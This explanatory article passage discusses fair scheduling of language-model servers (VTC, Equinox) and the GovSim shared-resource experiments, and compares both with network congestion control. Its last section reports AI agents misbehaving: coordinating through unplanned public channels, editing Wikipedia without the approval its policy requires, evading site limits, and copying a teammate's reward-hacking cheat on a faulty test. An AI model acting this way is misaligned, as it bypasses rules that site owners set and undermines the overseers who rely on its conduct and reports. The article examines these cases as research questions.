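They also prove a limit on unfairness. Between two clients that always have requests waiting, the difference in service never exceeds twice the service counted for the longest possible input or for a batch full of output tokens, whichever is larger. Output tokens count double, and their smaller test server could hold 10,000 tokens, so the limit was 2 × 2 × 10,000 = 40,000. That is about 52 requests with 256 input and 256 output tokens each, and it stays the same however long the clients compete. No scheduler that keeps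 the server busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee a difference smaller than half this limit.

Sheng and colleagues compared VTC with the common practice of limiting each client's requests per minute. They replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models, at a total of 210 requests per minute. The gap in the table is the difference in service between each client and the best-served one, summed over all clients and excluding service that a client never requested.

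| Rule | Tokens per second | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 777 | 434 | 760 |
| VTC | 779 | 252 | 368 |
| 5 requests per minute | 340 | 84 | 144 |
| 20 requests per minute | 694 | 196 | 447 |
| 30 requests per minute | 747 | 309 | 694 |

The strictest limit gave the most equal service but lost more than half of the server's output, because it turned requests away even when there was room for them. A limit of 30 requests per minute kept little of that fairness. A limit of 20 gave a smaller average gap in service than VTC but a larger maximum gap, and produced 11 percent less output. The advantage of VTC is that nobody has to guess the right limit in advance. Each of the 27 "clients" in this test was a language model in the log, standing in for a real customer.

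A later design, *Equinox* (2025), disputes the use of tokens as the unit. Two clients can use the same number of tokens, one in many short requests and the other in long ones, and still differ in the quality of service they receive and the amount of hardware they occupy. Equinox keeps two counters for each client, one for fairness as users experience it and one for the resources the client uses, and combines them with predictions of what each request will need.

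Both designs schedule single requests, but an agent's task may need a long series of them. If each request waits four seconds, a person asking one question waits four seconds in total, while an agent that makes 50 calls in a row waits more than three minutes. VTC also gives an agent no credit for the time between calls, when it is running a program or loading a web page. The agent has no request waiting then, so the fourth step cancels its claim to the service it didn't use. A customer with a single agent may therefore get much less than an equal share of a busy server. Running several agents at once would raise the customer's use up to that share. Adding more agents after that would gain nothing unless they had separate accounts.

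### Sharing a pool that can run out

Another line of research examines how much language models take when no scheduler or other control stops them. Its standard test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Several agents share a pool of up to 100 units, which represents fish in a lake, grass on a pasture or a river's capacity to absorb pollution. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses these rules, in each round all agents choose at the same time how much to take. The remainder then doubles, up to a maximum of 100. The pool collapses if it falls below 5, and otherwise the game ends after 12 rounds.

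With five agents, each can take 10 units per round forever, since the remaining 50 double back to 100. If one agent takes 20 per round and the rest take 10, the pool starts the next round at 80 and the one after that at 40. The agents then request 60, which empties the pool. The greedy agent has taken at most 60 units, but it would have taken 120 over 12 rounds at 10 per round.

In the original study only a small fraction of models kept the pool going, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sums it up, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. More recent models do better but are far from reliable. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested eight of them in a version of GovSim where the agents could also change their own rules. In one of its games, with models that reason before they act, the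 averages were:

| Model | Rounds | Efficiency | Inequality (Gini index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.2 | 45% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 9.8 | 54% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 9.4 | 38% | 31% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.6 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 39% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 7.6 | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 2.8 | 19% | 3% |

Efficiency compares the harvest with the best possible one, and a Gini index of zero means that all agents got the same amount. Qwen 3.5 Flash shared most equally but ruined the pool soonest, much as the selfish senders reach a perfect Jain's index while losing 44 percent of their packets. The model's short games may partly explain its low inequality. Results varied widely between runs, by several rounds for some models, so the order in the middle of the table means little. None of the eight models is among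 the strongest now available.

GovSim doesn't show what happens when agents from different companies meet. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, builds each team of three or five agents on a single model so that differences in ability don't distort its results. That suits its purpose, but like experiments that pair a congestion controller only with its own copies, it doesn't show how different agents behave together. GovSim's agents also have equal rights to the pool. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* adds an agent that is allowed to take everything the others leave, which is closer to a service where some accounts have privileges.

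The comparison with networks is also loose because overuse can deplete a fish stock but not a link's capacity. A link that carries 100 megabits this second can carry another 100 in the next, however greedily its users behaved. Most servers are similar, so an overloaded website recovers once the load stops. GovSim is a better model for things that agents can use up, such as a monthly budget for paid searches or a small site owner's willingness to keep the site open.

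### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike network flows, AI agents can ask each other to wait, and some have found ways to communicate that nobody planned. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found messages from OpenAI's agents on public text-sharing sites, where the agents had been helping each other with tasks. At Wikimedia, agents that OpenAI probably operated took notes in a public notepad, but the foundation said this "did not appear to turn into coordination" (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Communication could help agents take turns on a busy service, but it could equally help them share ways around its limits.

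Agents can also read rules and follow instructions. In its robot policy, Wikimedia asks bots to use at most two simultaneous connections and 25 Mbps when they download media files. Cubic cannot take such a request into account, but an agent can look it up, and its owner can tell it to comply. An agent that can read a rule may still break it, however. OpenAI's agents made test edits on Wikipedia without the approval that Wikipedia's bot policy requires. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller) describes crawlers that ignore the site's published instructions and evade its limits.

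Behaviour can spread between agents within minutes, without retraining. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents a task with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, so the spread depends on the model. The experiments didn't test whether agents copy each other's overuse of a shared service.

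A site can identify its clients less reliably than a network provider, which knows which line a packet came from. Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can pretend to be a well-behaved bot, so a site that punishes bots by name may punish the wrong operator. Several teams in one large company may download the same data without knowing about each other, and a site that counts clients would treat them as separate users. Agents may also use access keys that belong to other people. Fortune describes a case in which agents' requests exposed one user's key in a public log.

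Many agents run on the same few models, so they may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a server that can answer 100 requests per second refuses 1,000 agents at once, and they all wait exactly 60 seconds before each retry. Each time they return, the server answers 100, refuses the rest and is then idle for most of a minute, so the last 100 agents get their answers ten minutes after the first refusal. If each agent had picked a random time within the first minute, the server would have received about 17 requests per second and answered them all. Flows using additive increase, multiplicative decrease reach equal shares because they all react at once, but here reacting at once leaves the server idle nearly all the time.

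How often this happens in practice is unknown. Fortune reports that agents requested a single page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. Those requests could have come from many copies of a model that all chose the same page, or from a few agents that kept requesting it.

Finally, agents' tasks differ in value far more than packets do. One agent may be checking a drug interaction while another downloads a page for the fifth time, and equal shares ignore that difference. PCC Proteus lets background transfers give way to urgent ones, but it relies on applications to report honestly which kind they are. A weighted version of VTC can give one client twice as much service as another, but the provider must decide which clients get more. Charging for the higher weight discourages false claims of urgency, but it favors owners who can pay more, even when a poorer owner's task,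 such as the drug check, is more important.
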